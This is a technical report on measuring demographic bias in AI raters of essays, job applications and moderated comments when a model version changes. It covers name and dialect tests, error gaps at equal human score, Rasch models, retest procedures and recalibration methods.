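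The two Claude models allow a rough comparison, though they are not consecutive releases. The difference between their race gaps could be due to chance, but the advantage for women fell from 5.80 points to 0.41. The table dates Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, which is a year too early. Anthropic announced Claude 3.5 Haiku that month, so the table may have the wrong date or the wrong model name. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the only Gemini model in the study, so the results can't show whether any Gemini upgrade changed the bias.

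### Whether the bias reversed between generations

Gao and colleagues conclude that hiring bias changed direction between model generations, but their older generation consists of one model, GPT-3.5-turbo, which may not date from 2023 as the paper states. The paper's date matches the one on OpenRouter's *OpenAI: GPT-3.5 Turbo* page, and OpenRouter was one of the services the researchers used to access the models. However, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the name gpt-3.5-turbo points to gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, a snapshot from January 2024. OpenAI shut down the March and June 2023 snapshots in September 2024, long before this study, which includes models from 2026. If the researchers used the general name, they therefore probably tested the January 2024 snapshot.

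That matters because Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) tested gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* and found the opposite bias. Through a public records request, they obtained real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district, and used the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded interview. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders, by changing the name, title, pronouns and college throughout the résumé and the interview transcript. The model summarised the candidate's qualifications and then gave several scores from 1 to 5, including an overall hiring recommendation.

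GPT-3.5 gave women moderately higher scores than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher scores than White ones. The seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral mostly did the same, although the racial gaps were smaller in Mistral's models. The general pattern persisted in GPT-3.5 each time the researchers changed the task. They reworded the prompt in four ways, dropped the summary, removed the interviews, told the model to follow US anti-discrimination guidance, and replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia.

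So the same model snapshot may have favoured White men in one hiring task and women and minorities in another. The tasks differed in many ways. Gao and colleagues used short invented profiles and asked for one word, while Gaebler and colleagues used long real applications and asked for a summary and scores. Either result could mislead an employer whose task is more like the one in the other study.

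Model size could also explain differences that look like effects of release date. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by 3.01 points, while Llama 3.3 70B, released four months later and almost nine times as large, showed no clear gap. The study can't separate the effects of release and size. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini are also small models, and the study doesn't show whether OpenAI's larger models changed in the same way.

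The share of yes answers changed too. A yes/no test can detect an effect of names only for candidates close to the model's threshold. When a model becomes stricter, different candidates are close to the threshold, so the gap can change even if names affect the model's assessments exactly as before. GPT-oss-120b's yes rate was 13% in the race test and 45% in the gender test, even though the prompt was the same and the profiles were similar. The paper does not explain this difference, which is large enough to suggest that the two tests ran under different conditions.

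The gaps are also small. GPT-3.5-turbo said yes to about 92% of White-named candidates and 90% of Black-named ones, which easily satisfies the four-fifths rule. Gao and colleagues note that this gap was larger than the 1.6 points found in a recent field experiment with human employers. But a gap in percentage points means little without the callback rate. White names received 50% more callbacks in the 2004 experiment, and about 2% more yes answers from GPT-3.5-turbo. The relative difference is larger for rejections, since the model rejected Black-named candidates about a quarter more often than White-named ones.

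Gao and colleagues suggest that later post-training pushed models towards favouring minorities and women, but this remains a hypothesis. They point out that the race and gender gaps are correlated across models, as they would be if one cause affected both. That correlation, calculated from the published gaps, falls from 0.31 across all thirteen models with both results to −0.07 when GPT-3.5-turbo is excluded. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, the published version of the Texas study, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) also suggest post-training as the cause but say they are unsure. A better test would compare an open-weight model before and after its post-training.

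### Newer versions with more bias

Other comparisons of OpenAI releases found that bias increased. Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026), in *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, showed models pairs of computer-generated faces. Earlier researchers had altered the faces to look more or less competent to people, although such impressions have little or no basis in fact. The first experiment asked the models to choose the more competent person. The second asked them to choose whom to appoint as university president, whose startup to fund, or who should manage a retirement portfolio.

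| Model | Chose the "competent" face: competence | Chose the "competent" face: decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 95.7% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.0% | 89.4% |

*A rater with no preference would be at 50%.*

The increase from GPT-4o to GPT-5 was largest for decisions between the most similar faces. GPT-4o chose the competent-looking face 48% of the time, no more than chance, and GPT-5 did so 91% of the time. This is good evidence that an upgrade can make irrelevant features affect decisions more often. It doesn't show that GPT-5 gives the face more weight when it has other information, because the models had none in this test. Lehr and colleagues also mention that their prompt told the models to rely on instinct when unsure. With that instruction, a model that detects small differences more accurately would choose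 more consistently even if it gave each difference very little weight. The result is most relevant to raters that receive photographs or video of applicants, and the simplest protection is to leave the images out.

To study stereotypes in writing, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026), in *When LLMs Imagine People*, had each of twelve models invent 10,000 people. They then measured how strongly a person's name, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation predicted their social class, education, occupation and main interest. On their scale, 0 means no association and anything above 1 is "very high". The average fell from 0.80 for GPT-3.5 to 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.68 for GPT-4o, then rose to 0.84 for GPT-4.1 and 0.95 for GPT-5. The rise was not uniform; for example, the association between gender and social class was weaker in GPT-5 than in GPT-3.5.

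Writing personas is a different task from rating essays, so a model that writes stereotyped characters may still give equal scores to identical essays. The persona results are a reason to test a new version for bias, but they can't substitute for that test.

Stating a writer's identity outright can also change scores. *Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment* (2026) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 score writing by 652 adolescents on a 100-point scale. Adding demographic details to the prompt raised scores by 2.22 points on average, while adding a rubric lowered them by 3.04. With both, scores were 0.50 points higher than with neither, but the difference was not significant.

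The rubric did not remove the effect of the demographic details, although the study describes the effects of the two as offsetting each other. Among prompts with a rubric, adding the details raised scores by about 3.5 points, from 3.04 below the starting level to 0.50 above it. The study compared groups only on prompts without a rubric, where adding the details significantly raised scores for White, Hispanic and mixed-race students and for transgender and gender-diverse students, but not for Black or Asian students. This doesn't establish that the increases differed between groups, because results for smaller groups are less certain. The study also didn't test irrelevant details, such as a favourite sport, so scores may have risen simply because the prompt contained more about the writer. The practical solution is to keep demographic details out of the rater's prompt.

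### How the design of a test affects its result

Martin Lukk's earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but placed some minorities lower when ranking requests side by side. If this pattern held generally, a team could make a version look biased in either direction by choosing the format. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the pattern also appears in hiring, lending and medical triage. They gave each of twelve applications per field 40 different names. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four.

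None of the 36 differences between demographic groups was significant after correction for multiple tests, and the reversal did not appear. In hiring, applications with Black names were rated 0.047 points higher than those with White names, with an interval of 0.002 to 0.092. Vohra and Ravikiran also ran an equivalence test, which ruled out a ranking penalty for Black names in hiring as large as the one Lukk had found for Asian names. The rankings in lending and triage were too imprecise to rule out a penalty that large.

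They also added artificial biases to the triage data to test whether their method could detect them. The method estimated an added gap of 0.50 as 0.48. It estimated a gap of 0.10 as 0.08, with an interval that included zero, so it could miss a bias of that size. A team running a re-test can do the same with its own data, for example by subtracting a known amount from every score in one group and checking whether the analysis detects the difference.

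The paper's title overstates its results. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, about twice the largest demographic effect on ranking, but the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. Neither rewording the instructions nor collecting answers through function calls detectably changed the demographic gaps. A mistake that the researchers found in their own work is a better argument for designing tests carefully.

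The researchers tested two rewordings of the hiring prompt on a smaller set of applications and names. With the original prompt, Black-named applications had averaged 3.20 and White-named ones 3.15. With the first rewording, the averages were 3.01 and 3.43, which looked like a substantial bias. But the procedure that assigned names in the smaller set had given the Black names weaker applications. After the researchers reassigned the names so that every application had the same mix, the averages with that rewording were 3.23 and 3.17. A team that made this mistake when testing a new version would have mistaken a flaw in its test set for bias in the model.

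Models can also recognise some tests easily. When the models saw the same application under four names side by side, they gave all four copies the same rank. Asked afterwards what the request was for, they described 89% of these groups as fairness or bias tests. They also gave equal ranks to copies that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties may reflect the identical qualifications rather than recognition of the test. Either way, comparing these copies side by side doesn't show how the model treats applicants whose qualifications differ. When the models described single applications, they never mentioned a fairness test, which is a good reason to send each copy in a separate request.

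Turning on reasoning may also change the gap. When Vohra and Ravikiran did this for two models, the rating advantage for Black names in hiring fell from 0.075 points to 0.009, though the test was small and exploratory and the two intervals overlap. If an old version ran without reasoning and the new one runs with it, a smaller gap could come from that setting rather than from the new version.

A name test measures only how a model responds to names, not to other signs of identity. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo et al., 2026) removed names from 100 invented résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with particular groups. The 18 models could usually infer a candidate's ethnicity and gender from these details, and as a group they favoured résumés with details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Asking for a short explanation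 before the verdict increased the disparities in some models. Gaebler and colleagues found that removing names and pronouns from the Texas applications had little effect on how often each group reached a given score. Measuring group differences in real writing requires a separate test with human scores.

A result from one task is also weak evidence about another. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) tested eight models in nine areas of use, on a scale where 1 is fairest. Llama 3.2 3B scored best of the eight in education (0.87) but second-worst in recruitment (0.22).

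### Running the same test on both versions

Many features of a test can affect the measured gap, so a comparison between versions is informative only if the test stays the same.

1. Take real or realistic work from the task in question, especially work near the cutscore, and make copies that differ only in the cue.
2. Use many names for each group, and give every piece of work the same mix of groups.
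3. Fix the prompt, rubric, answer format, settings and parser. If candidates appear together, balance the order in which they appear.
4. Score each copy in a separate request with both versions, and score some copies twice under the same name to measure noise.
5. Subtract the old version's gap from the new one's for each pair, then calculate the average change and its interval. If one piece of work supplies several pairs, resample whole pieces of work.
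6. In separate requests, ask each version to identify the group that each name suggests.

Gaebler and colleagues included a similar check, and in most cases the models identified the intended race and gender more than 90% of the time. If a new version shows no gap because it doesn't associate the names with any group, its ratings may still change when the cue is clearer.

Yes/no tests need a lot of pairs. Each pair contributes 1, 0 or −1 to the gap, so the variance of these contributions is close to $p$, the share of pairs with different answers. For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of pairs needed to detect a gap of $\delta$ is about

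$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,p}{\delta^2}.$$

If a rater's answers differ within 5.8% of pairs, as GPT-3.5-turbo's did, a team needs about 4,600 pairs to detect a gap of one percentage point. Detecting a one-point *change* in that gap between two versions takes about 10,000 pairs if the other version's answers differ within 7.4% of pairs, as GPT-5.4-mini's did, and the noise in the two versions is independent. When the rater gives numerical scores, the team should test those too, because they can reveal small effects that don't change the decision.

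Sometimes the test can't stay the same because the new version doesn't support the original settings, as with GPT-6 Astra and the settings Gao and colleagues used. The old version then has to be retested, while it is still available, under settings as close as possible to the new one's. OpenAI scheduled gpt-3.5-turbo to shut down on 23 October 2026 and had already removed chatgpt-4o-latest, the alias that Lehr and colleagues used for GPT-4o, in February. Saved answers from both models are still useful for comparison, but only with new tests that use the same items, prompts and settings.

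## Testing whether scoring errors differ between groups of people

A rater can pass every name test and still score one group too harshly, because dialect, first language and style can also reveal a writer's group. To detect this, a team has to compare the rater's errors between groups, using work that people from each group wrote.

### What the writing gives away

The same models can show opposite biases for names and dialects. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, yes/no questions about short self-introductions. When only the name changed, all 19 were more likely to call a person with a Black name hireable, by 3 percentage points on average. When the same introduction was in African American Vernacular English instead of standard American English, all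 19 were less likely to call the writer hireable, by 31 points on average. An employer that tested only names would have concluded that these models slightly favour Black applicants.

The size of the dialect effect is uncertain. The test used only 15 pairs of introductions, and Törnberg produced the dialect versions by applying a list of nine grammatical features. Each request also mixed texts in both dialects, and the contrast may have widened the gap. However, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites evidence that artificial dialect texts underestimate the effects of real ones. In that paper's own audit, models gave different sentiment labels to the two dialect versions of a text in 15% to 53% of pairs.

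The problem extends beyond American dialects. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found that ten models associated text in African American Vernacular English and a Nigerian vernacular with more negative adjectives than the same content in standard American English.

A new version could treat dialect differently because of its post-training, when developers often use reward models to score the model's answers. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), earlier research found that reward models often rate texts in African American Language lower and are about 4% less accurate on them.

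A lower score for a dialect is not always an error. In an exam that tests standard written English, a double negative may justify a lower score for grammar, but not for ideas. The two copies in a dialect test may therefore deserve different scores, unlike those in a name test. Scores from human markers who apply the rubric provide a reference for how large the difference should be.

### Errors at equal human score

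For each essay, the error is the rater's score minus the human score. The fairness test compares the average errors of two groups among essays with the same human score. With $\bar e_{A,s}$ for group A's average error on essays that humans scored $s$, the gap is

$$G = \sum_s w_s\left(\bar e_{A,s}-\bar e_{B,s}\right),$$

where the weight $w_s$ is usually the share of group B's essays with that score. A positive gap means that the rater is harsher with group B.

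Comparing the groups' overall errors can give the wrong answer. Suppose two groups each write 100 essays, and human markers give every essay a 2 or a 4. Rater X bunches scores towards the middle, averaging 2.5 on essays graded 2 and 3.5 on essays graded 4 in both groups. Rater Y does the same but also lowers every group B score by 0.6.

| | Essays graded 2 | Essays graded 4 | Average error, rater X | Average error, rater Y |
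|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20 | 80 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Group B | 80 | 20 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| **Overall gap** | | | −0.6 | 0 |
| **Gap at equal human score** | | | 0 | 0.6 |

Rater Y looks fair overall but is biased at every grade. Rater X gives equal work the same score regardless of group, but group A still loses marks on average because it has more strong writers. That loss harms group A, so a re-test should report both the overall gap and the gap at each grade. Stretching the scale would fix rater X, but no single conversion rule for everyone can fix rater Y.

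Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the human scores gives a *standardised difference*. Those scores have a standard deviation of 1 here, so rater Y's gap is 0.6 standard deviations, far above the usual subgroup limit of 0.10 or 0.15.

Because of regression to the mean, even a perfect rater can seem to favour the higher-scoring group when essays with the same human score are compared. Sorting the essays by one marker's scores and measuring errors against a second marker's removes this false gap for a perfect rater. If a rater bunches its scores, a small part of the gap remains, because the groups still differ slightly in true quality among essays the first marker scored the same.

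### Differential rater functioning in a Rasch model

The *many-facet Rasch model* estimates the same kind of gap in a different way. It treats a score as the result of several separate influences and places them all on one scale. For essay $n$, criterion $i$, rater $j$ and a writer from group $m$, the model is

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n-\delta_i-\alpha_j-\tau_k-\beta_{jm}.$$

The left side is the log-odds that the essay gets score $k$ instead of the score just below it. On the right, $\theta_n$ is the quality of the essay, $\delta_i$ the difficulty of the criterion, $\alpha_j$ the rater's severity (higher means stricter) and $\tau_k$ the difficulty of reaching score $k$. The last term, $\beta_{jm}$, measures differential rater functioning, which is the severity that rater $j$ applies to group $m$ beyond its usual severity.

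Suppose an essay would normally be equally likely to get a 3 or a 4, and $\beta$ is 0.4 for the writer's group. This multiplies the odds of a 4 by $e^{-0.4}$, or 0.67, so the probability of a 4 falls from 50% to 40%. If the old version had a $\beta$ of 0.1 for the same group, the upgrade increased $\beta$ by 0.3.

The Rasch model is useful when different people marked different essays, because it adjusts for each marker's severity. But the estimates of essay quality have to come from the human scores. If they came only from the rater being tested, and that rater scored a whole group too low, the model would underestimate the quality of that group's essays. The averages in the previous section are easier to explain to a school board and are enough when both versions have scored every essay.

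### English learners in primary school

Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, tested three language models on 541 essays by American children aged about 8 to 10, of whom 40% were English learners. They also tested PEG, an older kind of scoring engine that combines more than 800 text features and was trained on earlier essays on similar tasks. The language models received the rubric and five scored examples.

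| Rater | QWK, other students | QWK, English learners | Variance in error that group explains at equal human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.67 | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 1.6% |
| PEG | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.6% (not significant) |

All four raters agreed less with the human marker on English learners' essays. This alone doesn't show that they were less accurate, because QWK also falls when a group's scores are less spread out.

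The last column comes closer to the test defined above. Huang and Wilson first predicted each error from the human score, then checked how much the prediction improved when they added whether the child was an English learner. The percentages are shares of variance, so even a small one can correspond to a sizable difference between groups. For Claude, the square root of 0.016 is 0.126, and dividing that by 0.49, the standard deviation of a yes/no variable with 40% yes, gives 0.26. This means Claude's errors for the two groups differed by at least a quarter of a standard deviation of the errors. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the figure is about 0.2.

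PEG showed the opposite pattern to the language models. Its overall errors were significantly larger for English learners, but the difference was not significant at equal human score. Much of PEG's overall gap may have come from the mix of weak and strong essays, as with rater X. At equal human score, 0.6% and 0.9% are close, so the results don't establish that PEG was fairer than the language models.

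The paper also does not make clear which group benefited, because it defines the error as an absolute difference, which has no direction. Yet it describes the measure as a check for scores that are consistently too high or too low. A team running a re-test should publish the signed gap in points.

The disparities extended beyond grammar. Among responses with the same human score, GPT-4o's errors differed between the groups on five of the six criteria, including the development of ideas. Claude's errors also differed on five, all except the development of ideas.

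### GPT-4o by race and ethnicity

Two analyses of GPT-4o reached different conclusions about race. They are now mainly of historical interest, because OpenAI is withdrawing the model.

In June 2024, Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS drafted an analysis of 13,121 essays by American students in grades 8 to 12. They shared it with The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet. Human markers gave the essays an average of 3.7 out of 6 and GPT-4o gave them 2.8. GPT-4o scored Asian American students about 1.1 points lower than the human markers did, compared with about 0.9 points lower for White, Black and Hispanic students. Neither the human markers nor the model was given the students' race.

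The extra deduction for Asian American students may come partly from GPT-4o bunching its scores into a narrower range than human raters did. Humans gave 732 essays the top score, and GPT-4o gave it to three. Asian American students had the highest human average, 4.3, so a rater that seldom gives high scores would tend to lower their scores the most. If GPT-4o's score rose by only two thirds of a point for each extra human point, that alone would explain the additional 0.2. But bunching should also have produced different deductions for the other groups if their human averages differed, and their deductions were about the same. Comparing the groups at equal human scores would help settle the question, but the published account doesn't include that comparison.

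Some older engines erred in the other direction. A 2012 study described by The Hechinger Report found that ETS's e-rater tended to score TOEFL essays from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher than human markers did. Replacing an older engine with a language model could therefore change the direction of a bias as well as its size.

Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, had GPT-4o score about 5,200 unpublished essays for the Learning Agency, an education research organisation. They concluded that bias was minimal. Their main analysis compared the model's average scores across groups, and the largest gap, 0.71 standard deviations, was between Black students and Asian or Pacific Islander students. Human markers had also scored Black students lower, so this gap doesn't show whether the model made larger errors for one group.

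Burleigh and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's average with the human average within each group and found only small or negligible differences. But they counted a difference as practically significant only from 0.5 standard deviations, more than three times the looser of the usual limits for subgroups, so a difference that a testing programme would reject could be counted as small. They suggest comparing students whose work is of equal quality as a next step.

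For Asian and Pacific Islander students, GPT-4o's average score did not differ significantly from the human raters' average, unlike in the ETS analysis. The Learning Agency's prompt included a sample essay for each score and the share of essays that received that score, while the ETS prompt had no examples. The essays also differed, so the prompt may not be the reason for the different results.

### First language in the TOEFL essays

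The most detailed evidence on first language comes from Gayed, whose fine-tuned Gemma 3 model scored 12,100 TOEFL essays, 1,100 from each of eleven language groups. The public data include only a low, medium or high band for each essay, based on ratings by at least two ETS markers. Gayed compared the model's scores across language groups within each band.

| First language | Offset within human band (SD) | Agreement with human band | High-band essays that the model placed lower |
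|---|---|---|---|
| German | +0.55 | 76.5% | 14.4% |
| French | +0.32 | 75.9% | 20.7% |
| Hindi | +0.29 | 78.4% | 20.2% |
| Spanish | +0.11 | 77.5% | 24.9% |
| Turkish | −0.01 | 79.8% | 25.6% |
| Italian | −0.01 | 75.6% | 29.4% |
| Telugu | −0.10 | 79.1% | 31.4% |
| Chinese | −0.23 | 78.5% | 42.5% |
| Arabic | −0.24 | 76.1% | 40.7% |
| Japanese | −0.34 | 79.1% | 48.4% |
| Korean | −0.34 | 79.2% | 42.3% |

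*Positive offsets mean higher model scores than average for essays in the same human band.*

Overall agreement hardly varied between groups, and was slightly higher for Japanese and Korean writers than for German ones. But if a university required a high-band score, the model would have failed almost half of the Japanese writers who had earned one, and only a seventh of the German writers who had. Overall agreement does not reveal this gap because a rater that is harsh with a group scores more of that group's weak essays correctly.

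Part of the offset may reflect real differences in quality. The high band runs from 4 to 5, and German writers' essays may have been closer to 5. A rough calculation suggests that such differences explain only some of the gap. Suppose that scores for the four European-language groups and for the three East Asian groups each follow a bell curve that matches their shares of low, medium and high essays. The European writers' essays would then be better by about 0.1 points within the medium band and 0.2 within the high band, but the model scored them 0.33 and 0.30 points higher. Errors in the human marking could account for some of the rest.

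Gayed found no sign that the mix of languages in the fine-tuning essays caused the offset. Korean writers had supplied 56 of those essays and Spanish writers 52, but their offsets were −0.34 and +0.11, respectively. In an earlier study that Gayed cites, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 also overrated German writers. Both studies used the same essays and the same coarse bands, so hidden differences in essay quality could have affected both results. The original ETS scores, or a new independent rating of a sample, would show more clearly whether they did.

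### The target of a text and its author

In content moderation, a text may be about a different group from the one its author belongs to. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, tested how models treat the groups that comments target. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered ten questions about each of 5,990 social media comments, such as whether it was insulting or called for violence. The researchers fitted the Rasch model above, with $m$ as the group the comment targeted, and used human annotators' ratings to set a fixed hatefulness level for each comment.

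Of the 126 terms for differential rater functioning (one for each of nine models and 14 target groups), 82 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 6 at the 5% level, or 13 at the 10% level, the loosest one marked in the paper. These differences were therefore common, but not necessarily large, because even small effects can be significant with thousands of comments.

In this study, a more severe rater is less likely to call a given comment hateful. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall severity would predict, and they generally flagged comments about gay people less readily. The more capable models generally flagged comments about Black people less readily than predicted, while the less capable models flagged them more readily. A platform that replaced a weak model with a strong one might therefore leave up more abuse of Black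 people, even if overall agreement improved.

Across a wider set of 33 models, severity rose with general capability (correlation 0.52), which accounts for about a quarter of the variation in severity. This suggests that an upgraded model may flag fewer comments, but the relationship is too weak to predict the effect of any particular upgrade. The comparison also used only 70 comments, and many of the models came from the same few companies.

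None of this shows how the models score text written by people in these groups. A model could readily flag insults aimed at Black people and also wrongly flag harmless messages by Black writers. In Törnberg's dialect test, 18 of the 19 models were more likely to classify a message as toxic when it was in African American Vernacular English. A moderation team needs to record the group of both the target and the author and test for differences by each, while a school usually needs to do this only for the author.

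### Measuring what an upgrade changed

To find out whether an upgrade changed the gap, the team compares the groups' average shifts from the old version to the new. If $d$ is an essay's new score minus its old one, the change in the gap and its 95% interval are

$$D = \bar d_A-\bar d_B, \qquad D \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{s_A^2}{n_A}+\frac{s_B^2}{n_B}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the shifts in each group and $n$ the number of essays. Here is an invented example on a 1,000-point scale.

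| | Essays | Error, old version | Error, new version | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 250 | −50 | −175 | −125 |
| Group B | 250 | −60 | −210 | −150 |
| **Gap (A minus B)** | | 10 | 35 | 25 |

If the shifts have a standard deviation of 80 points in both groups, the interval is 25 ± 14, or 11 to 39, so the upgrade has clearly widened the gap. If the human scores have a standard deviation of 180 points, a limit of 0.10 standard deviations is 18 points. That lies inside the interval, so the team needs more essays to tell whether the change exceeds the limit. With the standard deviations from Sunkavalli's five version changes, the margin would be between 8 and 18 points instead of 14.

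An upgrade that stretches or compresses the scale will shift groups differently if their work differs in quality. To allow for this, the team can fit a regression to the shifts,

$$d_i = a + b\,G_i + c\,h_i + \text{error},$$

where $G_i$ is 1 for group A and 0 for group B, and $h_i$ is the human score. The coefficient $b$ is then the difference between the groups' shifts at equal human score. If the effect of quality doesn't follow a straight line, it is safer to compare the shifts separately at each score.

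A search for published studies that make this comparison for successive GPT, Gemini or Claude releases found none.

Oketch, Lalor and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide*, came closest to such a re-test. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and several open models score 2,466 exam answers by English learners, then compared the errors between Asian and non-Asian writers, and between writers aged 25 or under and older writers. Their statistical model included a term for whether the gap between groups differed from rater to rater, which a re-test needs. They found little bias with most kinds of writing, but differences of up to 5% with commentaries and suggestions. They show the gaps in charts but give no estimate or interval for how the gaps changed from one release to the next. They also did not compare writers who had received the same score from human raters.

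Törnberg's study included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its code and data are public, so someone could calculate how the models' response to dialect changed between releases. That would not show whether errors on real essays changed. For now, there is no published figure for that change, so an organisation that upgrades its rater has to measure it itself.

### When the human scores are biased

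A serious objection to all these tests is that human markers may be biased too. Let $b_m$ be the number of points by which the model unfairly marks group B below group A, and $b_h$ the same for the human markers. The test measures

$$G = b_m-b_h.$$

If the model and the human markers are both biased against group B by 30 points, the measured gap is zero and the bias goes unnoticed. If only the humans are biased, the gap is −30 and the model seems to favour group B. This matters particularly for engines like PEG that learn from human scores, because they can learn the markers' bias too.

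The human bias drops out when the team compares two versions, since

$$(b_{\text{new}}-b_h)-(b_{\text{old}}-b_h) = b_{\text{new}}-b_{\text{old}}.$$

A team can therefore measure how much an upgrade changed the treatment of a group even if the team's human scores are unfair, but it can't tell from that measurement which version is fairer.

If the team assigns essays to markers at random, the Rasch model can also estimate a $\beta$ for each marker and show whether any of them score a group more harshly than their colleagues do. It can't detect a bias that all the markers share. In Huang and Wilson's study, the two human markers disagreed more when scoring the development of ideas in English learners' essays, though only 57 essays had two human scores.

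A paired test on people can detect a shared bias. The team takes essays written in a dialect and asks someone who knows it well to rewrite them in standard English without changing the ideas. For each essay, half the markers score the original and half score the rewrite. If the originals get lower scores for ideas, the markers are letting dialect affect a criterion it should not affect. The rewriting has to be careful, because clearer sentences can also make an idea look better.

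Another check is to recruit markers from the groups concerned. Sachdeva and colleagues found in 2022 that people rate hateful comments differently when the comments target their own group. A difference between these markers' scores and those of other markers gives a range for the human bias, but it doesn't show which set is right.

The team can then work out how biased the human scores would have to be to change its conclusion. In the example above, the human markers would have to have favored group B over group A by 35 points for the new version to be fair, and by 10 points for the old version to be fair. If the checks suggest that the markers were too harsh on group B, both versions are more unfair to that group than the measured gaps indicate.

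## Deciding whether to recalibrate, rescore, keep the old version or withdraw the rater

A re-test has to end in a decision about the new version, and often about work the old version has already scored. The table matches likely findings to actions and estimates the human marking time for an exam with 10,000 essays, assuming five minutes per essay.

| Finding | Action | Cost for 10,000 essays |
|---|---|---|
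| All scores have moved by a similar amount, or the scale has stretched | Recalibrate the new version's scores | Little if an anchor set exists; otherwise over 80 hours of marking |
| The ranking has changed, and the new ranking is acceptable | Rescore any past work that people will compare with new work | About $42 per run; results already sent out may change |
| The new version fails, but the old one is still available | Keep the old version for now | Nothing until the provider retires it |
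| Errors near the cutscore are too large | Send those cases to humans | About 210 hours if humans mark a quarter |
| The scores have collapsed, or no available version passes | Withdraw the rater | About 830 hours |

*The price per run uses the average cost per call in Sunkavalli's study. Models that reason first usually cost more.*

### Four ways to recalibrate

Recalibration converts the new version's scores to the established scale. The conversion rule is derived from the anchor set and can target either the human scores or the old version's scores. The table applies four methods to five invented essays scored out of 100, with the human scores as the target.

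| Essay | New version | Human | Offset | Linear | Equipercentile | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 45 | 35 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 55 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 50 | 75 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 70 |
| 4 | 60 | 65 | 75 | 80 | 75 | 70 |
| 5 | 70 | 95 | 85 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| **Average error** | 15 | | 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

**Mean offset.** The human scores average 65 and the new version's average 50, so every essay gets 15 more points.

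**Linear.** This method matches the spread as well as the average. With $\mu$ for an average and $\sigma$ for a standard deviation, a model score $m$ becomes

$$\mu_h + \frac{\sigma_h}{\sigma_m}(m-\mu_m) = 65 + 1.5\,(m-50).$$

An alternative is the regression line, which minimizes the squared errors. Its slope is the slope above multiplied by the correlation, here 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, so it pulls scores towards the average.

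The **equipercentile** method replaces each model score with the human score of the same rank. In a large set, a score at the model's 30th percentile becomes the score at the humans' 30th percentile. The method does not use information about which essay earned which human score. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) adapts it to raters that score a continuous stream of work.

**Isotonic regression** finds the values closest to the human scores, under the constraint that these values never fall as the model's score rises. Humans gave essay 3 a 75 and essay 4 a 65, but the model scored essay 4 higher, so both essays get the average of the two human scores, 70.

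The last two methods have the smallest errors in the bottom row, but each rule was fitted to these five human scores, so a fair comparison needs other essays. The two flexible methods also have no data to fit outside the range of the anchors. If the model scored a new essay at 20, the offset would raise it to 35, the linear rule would leave it at 20, and isotonic recalibration would normally raise it to 30, the same as essay 1.

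Isotonic recalibration can also compress scores near the top of a scale. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used 330 expert scores to recalibrate three models that had rated diagnoses too strictly. Every score rose, but none could exceed the maximum of 5, so the scores ended up closer together.

Simple rules are the better choice when anchors are scarce. In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a linear method matched a neural network's average error with 100 anchors and reproduced the distribution of scores better. With 1,500 anchors, the neural network was better on every measure. For new models that rate conversations, *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) recommends matching the mean and standard deviation of scores on a fixed set of 32 conversations.

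A few essays are often enough to detect an offset. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested five open-weight models on three essay collections. The median number of essays needed was 5 or 10, depending on the collection, but one case required 1,460 because the offset was tiny. Each criterion may need its own correction. On one collection, Llama 3.1 70B was stricter than humans by 0.12 points out of 5 for cohesion and by 1.04 for grammar.

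### What recalibration achieved on the Portuguese essays

Sunkavalli tried three of these methods in an exploratory analysis. In each of 200 trials, Sunkavalli fitted them on 100 anchor essays and tested them on 400 others. The error is a root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight.

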